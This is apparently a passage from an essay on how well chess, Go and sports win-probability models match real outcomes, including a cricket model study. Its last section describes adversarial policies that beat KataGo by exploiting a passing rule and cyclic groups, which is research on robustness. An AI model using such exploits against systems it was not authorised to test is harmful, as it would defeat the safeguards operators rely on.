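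The September 2026 change was much larger and in the opposite direction, from 385 to 304, so an advantage that the old scale showed as about +0.78 now shows as +1.00. The refit used engine versions from 19 August onwards. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) records that the developers added a new network that day, so the network is the likely cause, although the September note doesn't confirm this.

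An out-of-date fit can be badly miscalibrated. The March 2025 fit, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250329-1054* (2025), had $a = 377$ and $b = 71$ at the reference point. Those values convert $v = 304$ to a 26% chance of winning, while the September 2026 values convert it to 50%. If the developers had kept the old parameters, Stockfish would now report 26% in positions where it wins half the time. It would still play the same moves, because the model affects only the displayed win probabilities.

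### Leela's direct estimates

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) doesn't need a conversion model because its networks have predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately since July 2019, as Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains. One output in the post is 39.5%, 32.4% and 28.1%, which gives an expected score of 55.7%. The separate draw estimate distinguishes two drawn games from the final of an engine championship. In one, Lc0 put the chance of a draw below 50% until move 50, although Stockfish had shown 0.00 since move 22. In the other, it predicted a draw from early on. The draw in the first game doesn't prove Stockfish right, since a position with a 45% chance of a draw will often end in one.

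The network learns these probabilities from games that Leela plays against itself. Some of these games include deliberate blunders to add variety, and Lc0 (2023) describes a correction that removes their effect from the training data. The correction addresses the problem Trudeau and Bowling raised about AlphaZero's randomised training moves.

Leela's networks still differ in their draw estimates. Lc0's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) lists the estimates users can expect at default settings, which range from 43% for one older network to 65% for recent ones. According to the 2023 post, users should read this figure from the starting position of chess. If the estimates are all for that position, they can't all be right for the same players, though each might be roughly right for the games its network was trained on.

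A user can adjust the probabilities for particular players by entering the network's usual draw rate, the players' Elo ratings and the difference between them. Leela then widens or narrows the spread of results. The ratings refer to fast games, and the developers suggest adding 50 points for each doubling of thinking time. In one game analyzed in *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games*, setting the strength to 2800, the level of the world's best players, lowered the estimated chance of a draw, because even they make more mistakes than Leela.

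The 2023 post warns that the adjustment doesn't weaken the search. If White can win only with a combination that a club player would never find, Leela still finds it and raises its estimate of White's chances. The post doesn't compare the adjusted probabilities with the results of human games, so they are best read as informed guesses.

### The same score between engines and between people

Lichess, a free chess site, also converts Stockfish's scores into winning chances, but it fits the curve to human games. For a score of $c$ hundredths of a pawn, the formula that Lichess publishes simplifies to

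$$\text{Win\%} = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}.$$

It gives 50% for an equal position and has no separate term for draws, so it works as an expected score. The next table compares it with Stockfish's September 2026 model at the reference material count.

| Displayed score | Stockfish: win / draw / loss | Stockfish: expected score | Lichess formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% / 98.7% / 0.7% | 50% | 50% |
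| +0.50 | 7.5% / 92.4% / 0.1% | 54% | 55% |
| +1.00 | 50% / 50% / 0% | 75% | 59% |
| +2.00 | 99.3% / 0.7% / 0% | 99.7% | 68% |
| +3.00 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 100% | 75% |

At +1.00 the two conversions differ by 16 percentage points. Engines score 75% from there because the side with the advantage wins half the games and almost never loses, while people who are a pawn ahead often lose the advantage and sometimes the game. By the Lichess formula, people need an evaluation of about +3.00 to score as well as engines do at +1.00.

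The comparison is slightly unfair because the unit has changed. The formula's data came from games in June 2022, according to its developer's page, *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), before Stockfish adopted its present scale. The new scale made the scores smaller, according to the release announcement quoted in *Stockfish evaluation* (darmar, 2025), so +1.00 is a bigger advantage today than in the formula's data. If today's +1.00 equals an old +1.50, the formula should give 63%. Even if it equals an old +2.00, the formula should give 68%, still well short of 75%.

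The formula's accuracy also seems to depend on the players' strength. Its developer kept only games of at least eight minutes in which both players were rated 2300 or higher, the level of a strong amateur or better on Lichess. This left 75,000 data points. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* argues that the formula therefore underestimates grandmasters in slow games. It probably overestimates weaker players.

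Keren's study of cheating has some evidence on weaker players. After correcting Stockfish's values by isotonic regression, Keren compared the 1500-rated engines with people rated 1500 to 1520 on Lichess:

| Corrected expected score | Move 15: engines | Move 15: people | Move 30: engines | Move 30: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
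| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

People scored about 0.08 less than the engines on average, and 0.17 less in the worst case. Engines and people with the same nominal rating evidently convert advantages at different rates, so matching a planner's simulated players to real ones by rating alone may not be enough.

In the engine columns, a corrected value of 0.75 at move 15 led to an average result of only 0.67, whereas perfectly corrected values would match the engines' results. The curves may fit new games less well than the games that produced them, or Keren may have selected the positions differently for the two steps. The paper doesn't explain the gap. It also doesn't give the number of games behind the curves or the calibration error before and after the correction, so it is better evidence of a difference between populations than of how well isotonic regression works.

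### When engines call a position equal

A formula like Lichess's gives the same chance of winning to every position with the same score, but people may find some of these positions harder to play than others. Park (2026) tested this in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The study used 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish 18 rates within a tenth of a pawn of zero. Lichess players reached these positions 16.1 million times in the sample from October 2025.

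Stronger players may prefer certain openings, so Park first predicted White's average score from the players' ratings and the speed of the game. The skew of a position is the difference between the actual score and this prediction, and its median size was about two percentage points. To rule out chance, Park split the accounts at random into two groups and measured every skew once in each group, using only games between its members. In 71 positions, both measurements were at least five points (about the effect of a 50-point rating advantage) in the same direction. When Park shuffled the second measurements among positions from the same opening, only about 24 positions met this standard.

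Positions with higher skews in the first group also tended to have higher skews in the second. For two positions from the same opening, a ten-point difference in skew in the first group corresponded to a difference of about seven points in the second (a slope of 0.69, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.74). Much of the drop from ten to seven is measurement noise. Comparing the full October sample with games from June 2026, which roughly doubled the data behind each measurement, gave a slope of 0.90.

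Differences in Stockfish's score within the tenth-of-a-pawn band explained only about 2% of the variation between positions from the same opening. The players' thinking times are more informative. Where the skew was large, the disfavoured side spent about 4.2 seconds on its move, compared with 2.5 for the favoured side. This suggests that the disfavoured side has the harder task, but the favoured side could also be playing prepared moves. Park can't separate the two explanations because the players chose their own openings, and 76% of the data come from blitz.

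The skew favoured White in both groups in 566 positions and Black in both groups in 671, so an ordinary calibration check would miss most of it. Pooling all the "equal" positions in one bin would largely cancel the opposing skews and make the expected scores look well calibrated, even though a player who chose the right openings could gain several points.

The error is much larger for draws. With nearly all the pieces on the board and a score of 0.00, Stockfish's model puts the chance of a draw above 95%. In Park's data, players drew about 4% to 5.5% of their games, depending on their rating. The expected score of 50% is about right for these players, but the separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss are far off.

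### Win rates in Go

Different Go networks can give very different win rates. lightvector, the developer of KataGo, told Go players that the meaning of a win rate depends heavily on the network that produced it. lightvector's example was the ELF network, from the program ELF OpenGo, whose win rate shoots up to 95% as soon as someone makes a small mistake in the opening. The advice in Spight's thread was to choose one network that isn't vastly stronger than the player and learn from experience what its win rates mean, which is in effect recalibration by hand.

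Two papers on collections of professional games, *PGD* (2022) and *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022), also report that win-rate estimates from ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, another Go program, fluctuate dramatically when the players are close in points. Both favour KataGo, which also estimates the score. Their wording on this point is almost the same, so they are better counted as one observation.

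A jump to 95% may be correct. Suppose a player is two points ahead and the final margin is normally distributed around that lead. With a hypothetical standard deviation of 1.2 points for games between two very strong programs, the leader wins 95% of the time. With a hypothetical 10 points for games between amateurs, the leader wins only 58% of the time. Going from one point behind to one point ahead raises the chance of winning from 20% to 80% for the programs, but from 46% to 54% for the amateurs. ELF's figure could therefore be well calibrated for games against itself and badly overconfident for games between the people reading it.

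Estimates in points avoid part of this problem, provided that an estimated point is worth one actual point. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, lightvector discussed this with Spight and offered to train KataGo to predict the number of points that would make the game fair, which would reduce its self-play efficiency by several percent. Anyone can test such an estimate. If KataGo estimates that Black is ten points ahead, the two sides should win equally often when White is given ten extra points.

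Users also have reason to distrust any network in certain positions. lightvector (2019), in *Score mean versus probability*, advised care with KataGo's estimates when the game depends on a large group in danger, a difficult capturing race, or a big unresolved ko, a fight in which the players take turns recapturing a stone. In Spight's thread, the user chut reported that Leela Zero kept misreading ladders, long chases across the board that a beginner can learn to follow. It was running on a phone with ten seconds per move, so a longer search might have avoided the mistakes.

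None of these reports measures calibration, and there appears to be no published reliability diagram for a Go network. The closest substitute is AlphaGo Zero's squared error on professional games.

The 98,043 professional games in *PGD* could supply the data for a calibration diagram. An analyst could take one position from each game, run a fixed network with a fixed amount of search, and compare the win rates with the results. If 10,000 positions had win rates near 80%, the standard error of the observed frequency would be 0.4 percentage points. The comparison would show how well the network's win rates match the results of professional games. Checking them for self-play would require the program to play against itself from the same positions. Capturing races and the other cases on lightvector's list would need separate curves.

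## Sports win-probability models checked against results

Professional leagues play thousands of games and publish every result, so analysts have checked sports models against outcomes more thoroughly than anyone has checked Go engines. Some of these models also resemble planners in that they estimate the probabilities of single events and combine them into a win probability. The combining step can introduce error even when the individual estimates are right.

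### Fitted and computed probabilities

A directly fitted model, like the win-probability models described earlier, learns from the final results of past games. A computed model learns from single events, such as the yards gained on a play. It then calculates the win probability by simulating the rest of the game many times, or by backward induction, which works from the last play to the first, as in the random-walk football game.

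Computed models get more information from the same records because they get a separate outcome from every play. The American football data in *Analytics, have some humility* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2023) contain 600,825 plays but only 4,101 games with a winner. However, to build a computed model, analysts must write out the rules of the game as states and moves between them, and assume how one event affects the next. Brill and colleagues consider such models sensible when implemented correctly, but the public football models in use today are directly fitted.

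In *A Reinforcement Learning Based Approach to Play Calling in Football*, Biro and Walker (2021) built a computed model that is also a planner. From past plays they estimated how likely each choice, such as a run or a pass, is to lead from one state $s$ to another state $s'$. They then solved

$$V(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,U(s'), \qquad U(s) = \max_a V(s,a),$$

where $V(s,a)$ is the value of choice $a$ and $U(s)$ is the value of the state under the best choice. They measure value in expected points for most of the game and by winning or losing near the end.

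Biro and Walker assume that possessions are independent given the field position, score and time, and that all teams are equally good. They acknowledge that the assumption about teams is false but keep it because they have too little data to model each team separately.

Computed models need calibration checks as much as fitted ones do, but the available test can be small. *A Markov Chain Approach to Win Probability in Rugby Union* (2026) sorts its forecasts into ten bins and finds that some fall off the diagonal that marks perfect calibration. These deviations are hard to interpret because the test covers only 27 matches, and even the average result of all 27 would have a standard error of nearly ten percentage points.

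### Checks on directly fitted models

Yurko, Ventura and Horowitz (2018), in *nflWAR*, fitted a win-probability model to American football as a step towards rating players. Its inputs include the time left, the remaining timeouts and the score difference, adjusted for the points a team can expect from its field position. To test the model, they forecast each season using a version fitted to the other seasons. They plotted the results separately for each quarter of the game, and in all four the observed share of wins closely matched the predicted probability across the whole range.

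This is good evidence that the model is calibrated on average, and splitting by quarter rules out early-game errors that cancel late-game ones. The test slightly overstates the model's calibration, because Yurko and colleagues also used the left-out seasons to choose its variables.

The model omits team strength by design, so every game starts at 50%. Including it would give a player on a strong team too little credit for the team's wins. If the favourite in a game really has a 75% chance, the model underrates it by 25 points and overrates its opponent by the same amount, and the two errors cancel in the diagram. The 50% estimate would be useless for betting on that game, although the model is calibrated over all games.

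Binning also hides errors at the extremes. Suppose one bin covers forecasts from 95% to 100%, and a third of them are 99.9% when the true win probability is 99%. If the other forecasts are accurate, the bin's win rate is only 0.3 points below its average forecast, which is too small a gap to see on a chart. But losses in the misjudged situations are ten times as common as the model predicts.

Soccer is harder to model because goals are rare and many matches end in draws. In *Who Will Win It?*, Robberechts, Van Haaren and Davis (2019) compared four models on seven European leagues, fitting them on 5,967 matches and testing them on 2,227 from the following season. Three predicted a win, draw or loss directly: a logistic regression, a set of logistic regressions for different stages of the match, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. All three had trouble estimating the chance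 of a draw. The random forest's draw estimates became unreliable late in matches, but its other estimates were fairly good.

Their own Bayesian model was the only one with good calibration curves for wins, draws and losses. It combines the fitted and computed approaches. It divides the match into 100 time steps, estimates how many more goals each team will score, and calculates the chance of each result from those estimates. If the score is level with one step left and each team has a 1.5% chance of scoring in it, the chance of a draw is $0.985^2 + 0.015^2 = 97\%$. The model calculates this from the rules of soccer, whereas the other models have to learn it from examples.

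The calibration curves pool forecasts from all stages of all matches, so they reveal little about calibration in unusual states. Robberechts and colleagues argue that their model can handle a red card in the first minute because it shares information between time steps, but such matches are too rare to affect the curves. They also use the model to test the saying that 2–0 is the worst lead in soccer. When they set the score to 2–0 at every moment of every match in their data, the leading team's predicted win probability was always at least 70%, and usually 90% or more in the second half. These predictions are for altered matches, some of which have a 2–0 score almost from kick-off. The saying may well be wrong, but testing it requires matches that actually reached 2–0.

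*Inferring Events from Time Series using Language Models* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2025) compared the broadcaster ESPN's win probabilities at the start of each game with the results and found close agreement. The comparison was a side check in a study of whether language models can tell what happened in a game from changes in its win probability. The study's data cover 3,276 basketball games and 924 American football games. ESPN keeps the details of its model private.

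That check covers only the start of each game, when few teams have a win probability near 0% or 100%. The fixed-clock check by Pipping-Gamón and Wyner found most of the clear errors near those values. The same study found 16 basketball games in which the feed at some point gave the eventual loser a 100% chance of winning. Excluding these games barely changed the overall result, so a few faulty records do not explain ESPN's excess of severe collapses in basketball. Even one such forecast would still make the feed's log loss infinite.

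A famous collapse is weaker evidence against a model than people tend to think. On 5 November 2019, the Chicago Bulls led the Los Angeles Lakers 85–67 in the third quarter, and ESPN gave them a 96.9% chance of winning. They lost 118–112. By the formula for the loser's peak in the section on measurement, even a perfectly calibrated feed could give the eventual loser a chance of at least 96.9% at some point in up to 3.2% of games. That would be up to about 265 of the 8,276 basketball games that Pipping-Gamón and Wyner studied. People remember the Bulls game because of how it ended, so it isn't a fair test of the forecast.

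### Fourth-down decisions

Coaches and commentators use win probabilities to choose between actions, which requires more accuracy than describing a game. In American football, a team has four downs, or attempts, to advance ten yards. On fourth down, it can try to gain the remaining yards, kick a field goal for three points, or punt the ball to the other team. Analysts compare the estimated win probability of each option and publish recommendations. This method is a simple planner that looks one play ahead and evaluates the resulting positions with a directly fitted value function.

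Brill and colleagues analyze a decision the New England Patriots faced in 2023. The team trailed by four points in the third quarter and needed three yards for a first down, 17 yards from the end zone.

| Option | Chance it works | Win probability if it works | Win probability if it fails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go for it | 48% | 49.9% | 32.5% | 40.8% |
| Field goal | 90% | 40.6% | 32.0% | 39.7% |

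Going for it looks 1.1 percentage points better. A widely followed public model put the gain at 3.6 points and called the recommendation strong.

Brill and colleagues tested how much the answer depends on the data by refitting all their models to 101 resampled versions of the historical football data. They resampled games and then possessions within each game, with the correction from their random-walk study. Going for it came out ahead in 56% of the refitted models, and the field goal in 44%. The 90% interval for the gain ran from −4 to +5 points, so this evidence does not clearly favor either choice.

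Brill and colleagues call an original fourth-down recommendation confident if at least 83% of the refitted models agree with it, and uncertain if fewer than 67% do. Of all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, 48% had confident recommendations and 27% had uncertain ones. Most of the estimated gains were small, with 44% below one percentage point and 87% below four.

A reliability diagram can't show which option is better when the estimates are 40.8% and 39.7%, because both fall in the same bin. Whether the choice is right depends on the error in the difference between the estimates, which can be smaller than the error in either one if both are wrong in the same direction. This may be why about a fifth of the recommendations with a gain below one percentage point were still classed as confident. The optimiser's curse also applies, because the analyst reports the gain for whichever option has the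 higher estimate.

Despite the uncertainty, the common finding that coaches are too cautious still holds, although many individual recommendations don't. Among the confident cases, coaches kicked in 91% of those where kicking was better, but went for it in only 49% of those where going for it was better.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because resampling doesn't account for factors the model leaves out. Brill and colleagues give the example of distance, which the public data list in whole yards, although a few inches and a full yard are very different on fourth down. The data also don't include the play the coach has in mind. The Philadelphia Eagles have a short-yardage play that works much more often than the league average, so a recommendation based on the average would undervalue it.

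### A cricket model with accurate parts

The clearest test of a computed model comes from Twenty20 cricket. *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (Mishra, 2026) covers 1,162 run chases in the Indian Premier League from 2008 to 2026. It is a single-author preprint about one league, so its figures need confirmation elsewhere, but it examines why the model's probabilities are wrong with unusual care.

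Each side bats once, for at most 120 legal balls, and its innings ends early if it loses ten wickets. The side batting second knows its target, so three numbers describe the scoreboard: the balls left $b$, the wickets in hand $w$ and the runs still required $r$. Each ball yields zero to six runs or a wicket. If $p_k$ is the chance of $k$ runs and $p_W$ the chance of a wicket, the win probability is

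$$V(b,w,r) = \sum_{k=0}^{6} p_k\,V(b-1,w,r-k) + p_W\,V(b-1,w-1,r).$$

Suppose a side needs four runs from the last ball and has a 12% chance of scoring four, a 6% chance of scoring six and a 1% chance of scoring three, which would tie the match. If a tie counts as half a win, the side's win probability is $0.12 + 0.06 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.185$. The values for two balls left are calculated from those for one ball left, and so on back to the start. Mishra used data only to estimate the chance of each outcome on a single ball, which depends on the required run rate, the wickets in hand and the stage of the innings.

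The table compares the resulting win probabilities with the outcomes of the 998 chases up to 2023, which were also used for fitting. The required rate is in runs per six balls.

| Required rate | Balls in the data | Average stated chance | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 15,210 | 97.7% | 96.3% |
| 6–8 | 24,190 | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| 8–10 | 33,801 | 44.7% | 51.8% |
| 10–12 | 18,194 | 18.3% | 29.4% |
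| 12–14 | 8,034 | 8.0% | 16.5% |
| 14–16 | 4,021 | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| 18–22 | 2,133 | 1.1% | 2.2% |

The model overrates easy chases and underrates hard ones. The largest gap is in the 10–12 band, where it gives chasing sides an 18% chance and they win 29% of the time. In every band above 12, chasing sides win about twice as often as the model predicts, although the gap in percentage points fades for nearly hopeless chases, as Mishra notes. The figures for the hardest chases are uncertain because the balls in each band come from far fewer matches.

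Mishra describes the error as overconfidence in both directions. The model also seems somewhat biased against chasing sides, since its average forecast in the 8–10 band is below 50% and the actual win rate is above 50%. In the 164 matches from 2024 to 2026, the model still overrated the easiest chases and underrated the harder ones, by as much as 27 percentage points in the 8–10 band. Much of that larger gap comes from a rise in scoring.

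### Tracing the error to dependence between balls

Mishra first checked whether the three scoreboard numbers carry too little information by fitting XGBoost directly to results using only those numbers. Its log loss on the later matches was 0.437, compared with 0.531 for the basic version of the computed model, so the numbers contain enough information to improve on that version. Adding the number of balls the batter had faced changed XGBoost's log loss by only 0.0004, although cricket followers often say that a batter who has been in for a while is harder to get out.

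The estimates for single balls were not the problem either. In each band of required run rate, Mishra compared the model's probabilities for all eight outcomes with the actual frequencies. The probability of any outcome, or combination of outcomes, was off by at most 0.02, and in the four bands that contain most of the balls the largest difference was below 0.001.

If the outcome probabilities for each ball are right and the balls are independent given the scoreboard, backward induction must give the right win probability. Mishra concludes that the balls are not independent. The argument has a small gap because the frequencies are averages over each band of required rate, so errors in opposite directions within a band could cancel in the average but still affect the win probability.

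Dependence between balls can arise in two ways. Runs may come in bursts, with one good ball making another more likely, or all the balls in an innings may share something the scoreboard doesn't show, such as an easy pitch. To separate the two, Mishra took the runs scored off each ball, subtracted the average for that stage of the innings and number of wickets, and found a correlation of 0.044 between successive balls. Mishra then shuffled the balls within each innings, which removes any bursts but keeps the same pitch and players, and the correlation fell to 0.008.

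Shared conditions therefore account for about 18% of the correlation between successive balls, and the order of the balls accounts for the rest. The correlation exceeded that in the shuffled data by 0.036 for successive balls and 0.008 for balls five apart, and the excess had disappeared by ten to twenty balls apart. Wickets, by contrast, were slightly less common than expected just after another wicket. This rules out the popular explanation that the model overrates easy chases because it misses batting collapses. Bursts and lulls in scoring can explain both errors, since a burst can win a hard chase and a lull can lose an easy one.

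A simulation that draws each ball independently reproduces the model's errors, with an average gap of 6.1 percentage points across the bands. To restore the dependence between balls, Mishra replaced the single draws with runs of consecutive balls from real matches, each chosen to suit the match situation at its start. This preserves the real order of the balls and barely changes how often each outcome occurs. With runs of 20 balls, the average gap fell by 26%, to 4.5 points. Longer runs did not reduce it further. The result held in six repetitions with different random draws.

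The experiment shows that dependence between balls causes 26% of the error, and the rest remains unexplained. Mishra calls 26% a minimum because the simulation breaks the link between balls wherever one run ends and another begins.

Shared conditions may also matter more than the 18% suggests, because an easy pitch affects every pair of balls in the innings, while a burst affects only a few neighbouring balls. With 60 balls left, a correlation of 0.008 between every pair raises the variance of the total runs by $59 \times 0.008$, or about 47%. The excess correlation between nearby balls raises it by only about 20%. This comparison is rough because some of the 0.008 may reflect the required run rate, which Mishra didn't subtract, but it fits the earlier examples of plans whose parts share conditions.

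Mishra tried to isolate the effect of shared conditions by drawing all the balls of a simulated innings from one real innings in random order. The gap fell to 1.9 points. Mishra rejects this result because the simulation kept drawing balls that matched its current situation, so it nearly replayed the real innings and its outcome. The objection seems fair, but it means no simulation has yet measured the effect of shared conditions.

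### Why a later correction breaks the model

Recalibration could correct the model's win probabilities, for example by changing 18% to 29%. But Mishra also uses the model to divide credit for a win among players, by adding up how much each ball changed the win probability. This is fair only if a player who performs exactly as expected gets zero credit on average. The computed model guarantees this because each value is the average of the values that can follow it (the martingale property).

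Correcting the probabilities afterwards breaks this link. Suppose a side has an 18% chance, and the next ball will either raise it to 45%, with probability 0.4, or end the chase in defeat. These values are consistent because $0.4 \times 0.45 = 0.18$. Correcting them with the table changes 18% to 29% and 45% to 52%, while a lost match stays at 0%. The average after the next ball is then $0.4 \times 0.52 = 0.21$, but the corrected chance before it is 0.29, so the batter would lose eight percentage points on average for an ordinary performance.

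Fitting the win probability directly doesn't make credit fair either. If scoring comes in bursts, a side that has just hit a boundary has a better chance than the scoreboard implies, and a model fitted only to the scoreboard misses this. Its forecasts will then tend to keep rising after good balls, so some batters get credit for the model's error. Mishra's solution is to keep two models, the computed one for dividing credit and a calibrated one for stating the chance of winning. The computed model still needs adjusting to divide credit fairly, because its bias against chasing sides gave batters a combined surplus of 62 wins.

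A planner can likewise search with its original values, so that values at different depths stay consistent, and correct only the figure it reports. A correction that never reverses the order of two values would not change which plan it chooses.

### When scoring conditions changed

The 2024 to 2026 seasons were also a test of how the models cope with change. Batting sides had averaged 1.34 runs per ball in the earlier seasons, but they averaged 1.60 in the later ones, a rise of 19%. Mishra compared eight models on the 164 later matches:

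| Model | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast | 0.2503 | 0.0169 |
| Computed, same outcome chances in every state | 0.2040 | 0.2235 |
| Computed, chances depend on the state | 0.1637 | 0.1627 |
| Computed, with extra weight on recent seasons | 0.1489 | 0.1310 |
| Logistic, required run rate only | 0.1404 | 0.0773 |
| Logistic, several inputs | 0.1350 | 0.0700 |
| XGBoost, scoreboard numbers only | 0.1414 | 0.0771 |
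| XGBoost, all inputs | 0.1490 | 0.0847 |

The constant forecast has the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score, which shows the weakness of ECE described earlier. Among the useful models, the logistic regression with several inputs did best on both measures. A logistic regression that used only the required run rate beat every computed model and roughly matched XGBoost with three inputs.

XGBoost with all inputs was the worst of the four fitted models, although it had fitted the earlier seasons best. Mishra attributes this to the inclusion of the target total as an input. A flexible model could learn from older seasons that a target of 200 almost guaranteed defeat, but batting sides reached such totals more often in 2024. A logistic regression is less able to learn detailed patterns that later stop holding.

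The ranking of the fitted models is less certain than the table suggests, because all 18,010 balls come from only 164 match results. Some of the ECE of 0.07 or more is probably noise for the same reason. XGBoost was also at a disadvantage because Mishra left the 2023 season, the one most like the test data, out of its training data and used it to decide when to stop training. The advantage of the fitted models over the computed ones is better supported. When Mishra resampled whole matches, XGBoost's log loss was lower than that of the basic computed model, which used the same three inputs, by 0.026 to 0.174 (95% interval).

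Giving more weight to recent seasons lowered the computed model's Brier score from 0.1637 to 0.1489. The weights halve every 0.75 of a season, so the model was fitted almost entirely to the last few seasons before the test. The average scoring rate in its weighted data was still only 1.42 runs per ball, compared with 1.60 in the test period, because no earlier season had scoring that high.

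## Attacks on Go programs and methods that flag unfamiliar positions

Conditions in the cricket data changed without anyone trying to defeat the models, but an opponent in a game can look for positions that a program misjudges and steer play towards them. Researchers have done this to KataGo and recorded its win probabilities while it was losing.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. It started with random weights and learned from games against KataGo, much as AlphaZero learns from games against itself. The method differs from AlphaZero's in two ways: the adversary learned only from its own moves, to avoid imitating KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network instead of its own to choose KataGo's moves. This requires a running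 copy of KataGo but no access to its network's weights.

A program that loses every game learns slowly, so Wang and colleagues first trained their adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and switched to a stronger version each time the adversary won often enough. Once the adversary could beat the strongest network, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

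Their first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo uses, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The adversary left stones throughout KataGo's territory. KataGo, playing without search, passed without capturing them, and the adversary then passed too and won on points.

KataGo won three (1.2%) of 250 sampled games against the adversary. After its last move, its estimated win probability was above 99.5% in every game. On average, it predicted a win by 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. These forecasts have a Brier score of at least 0.978, close to the worst possible score of 1. The adversary's network estimated its own win probability at 98.6%, very close to the actual 98.8%. A neural network can therefore learn to judge such positions, and Wang and colleagues suggest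 that KataGo's network failed because the positions look very different from those in its self-play games.

To block the trick, the researchers added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. The researchers next trained a new adversary against KataGo with this rule, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training, and it found a more serious weakness.

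### How the cyclic attack wins

Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by occupying every empty point that touches it. Most groups branch without forming a loop, but the new adversary gets KataGo to build one that closes into a ring. KataGo then does not detect that the ring is in danger of capture.

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, in which KataGo used 1,600 visits per move. At move 20, the adversary started a small group in one quarter of the board that looked lost by normal standards. KataGo's stones closed around it and formed the ring. From move 74, the adversary took more than 100 moves to surround the ring from the outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with moves that a person who had played for only a few months might find. It played elsewhere, and the ring could no longer escape. KataGo had been far ahead, but losing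 so many stones at once put it decisively behind.

David Wu (lightvector), who develops KataGo, suggested that programs like it evaluate ring-shaped groups poorly, which are normally very rare. Wang and colleagues tested this by breaking the ring in a position from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone. The score changed by at most one point and the best moves stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. This is strong evidence that the ring itself causes the error.

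The adversary is otherwise a poor player. It ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level, after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. KataGo beats professionals, novices beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle because they put all players on one scale. A win probability computed from ratings would have made KataGo almost certain to beat the adversary.

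The next table shows how often the adversary won against KataGo without the rule on passing.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With the rule in place, the adversary still won 95.7% of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at a superhuman level above 128 visits, and that 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The two lowest figures are imprecise. For example, 36 wins in 50 games gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 83%.

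People can also use the attack. A Go expert on the research team learned it from the adversary's game records and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program on the same server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

### KataGo's estimate while it was losing

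In the game described above, KataGo's estimate was over 90% before move 10. In games it loses to this adversary, the estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then drops sharply, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring. In one game that Wang and colleagues picked at random, the estimate swung up and down between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates in the same games changed much more slowly and were less confident.

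The early estimate of over 90% may well have been accurate for self-play, although Wang and colleagues did not test this by having KataGo play both sides from there. The adversary had opened with poor moves, and a strong human in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage. Against the adversary, however, KataGo with 4,096 visits won fewer than 3% of its games. In the notation of the first section, the estimate was for $P(\text{win} \mid s, \pi, \sigma)$ with KataGo itself as the opponent $\sigma$. Replacing that opponent with the adversary lowered the true probability of winning from the same position by almost 90 points.

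After move 189 the position was lost, so KataGo's error was no longer just a wrong assumption about its opponent. Even so, its estimate may have been less wrong as a prediction of self-play results than it looks. If KataGo fails to detect the danger to the ring when defending it, it may also miss the chance to capture it when attacking. Many self-play games from such positions would then end as if the ring were safe, and their results would match the mistaken value. This would help explain how the error survived so much training, but confirming it would require playing KataGo against itself from these positions.

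Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a position they built by hand. Black can always win it with a strategy that human players find easy, but one missed reply is enough to lose. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. A 60% win estimate for Black would therefore be right for self-play in this position but 40 points too low for a person who knows the strategy.

A user who only sees the percentages could still detect the attack quickly. The formula for the loser's peak in the section on measurement implies that a calibrated program should lose after reaching 99% in at most about 1% of games. Two such losses in a row should happen at most about once in 10,000 pairs of games. After two such losses, the user would have good reason to stop trusting KataGo's percentages against this opponent, and losing two games of Go does little harm.

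### What more search repairs

The table shows that KataGo wins more games when it searches more. To check whether better judgement explains this, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo, playing at about 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier, weaker adversary. Their Go expert found KataGo's last chance to win in each game, choosing positions where the right and wrong moves were clear. The team then ran longer searches from those positions.

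| Visits | Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

The sample is small and hand-picked, but it shows that a longer search can correct many of these mistakes. Spight's check, which compares a short search with a longer one, would also have worked well here, since KataGo's preferred move changes between 1,600 and 500,000 visits in at least eight of the ten positions.

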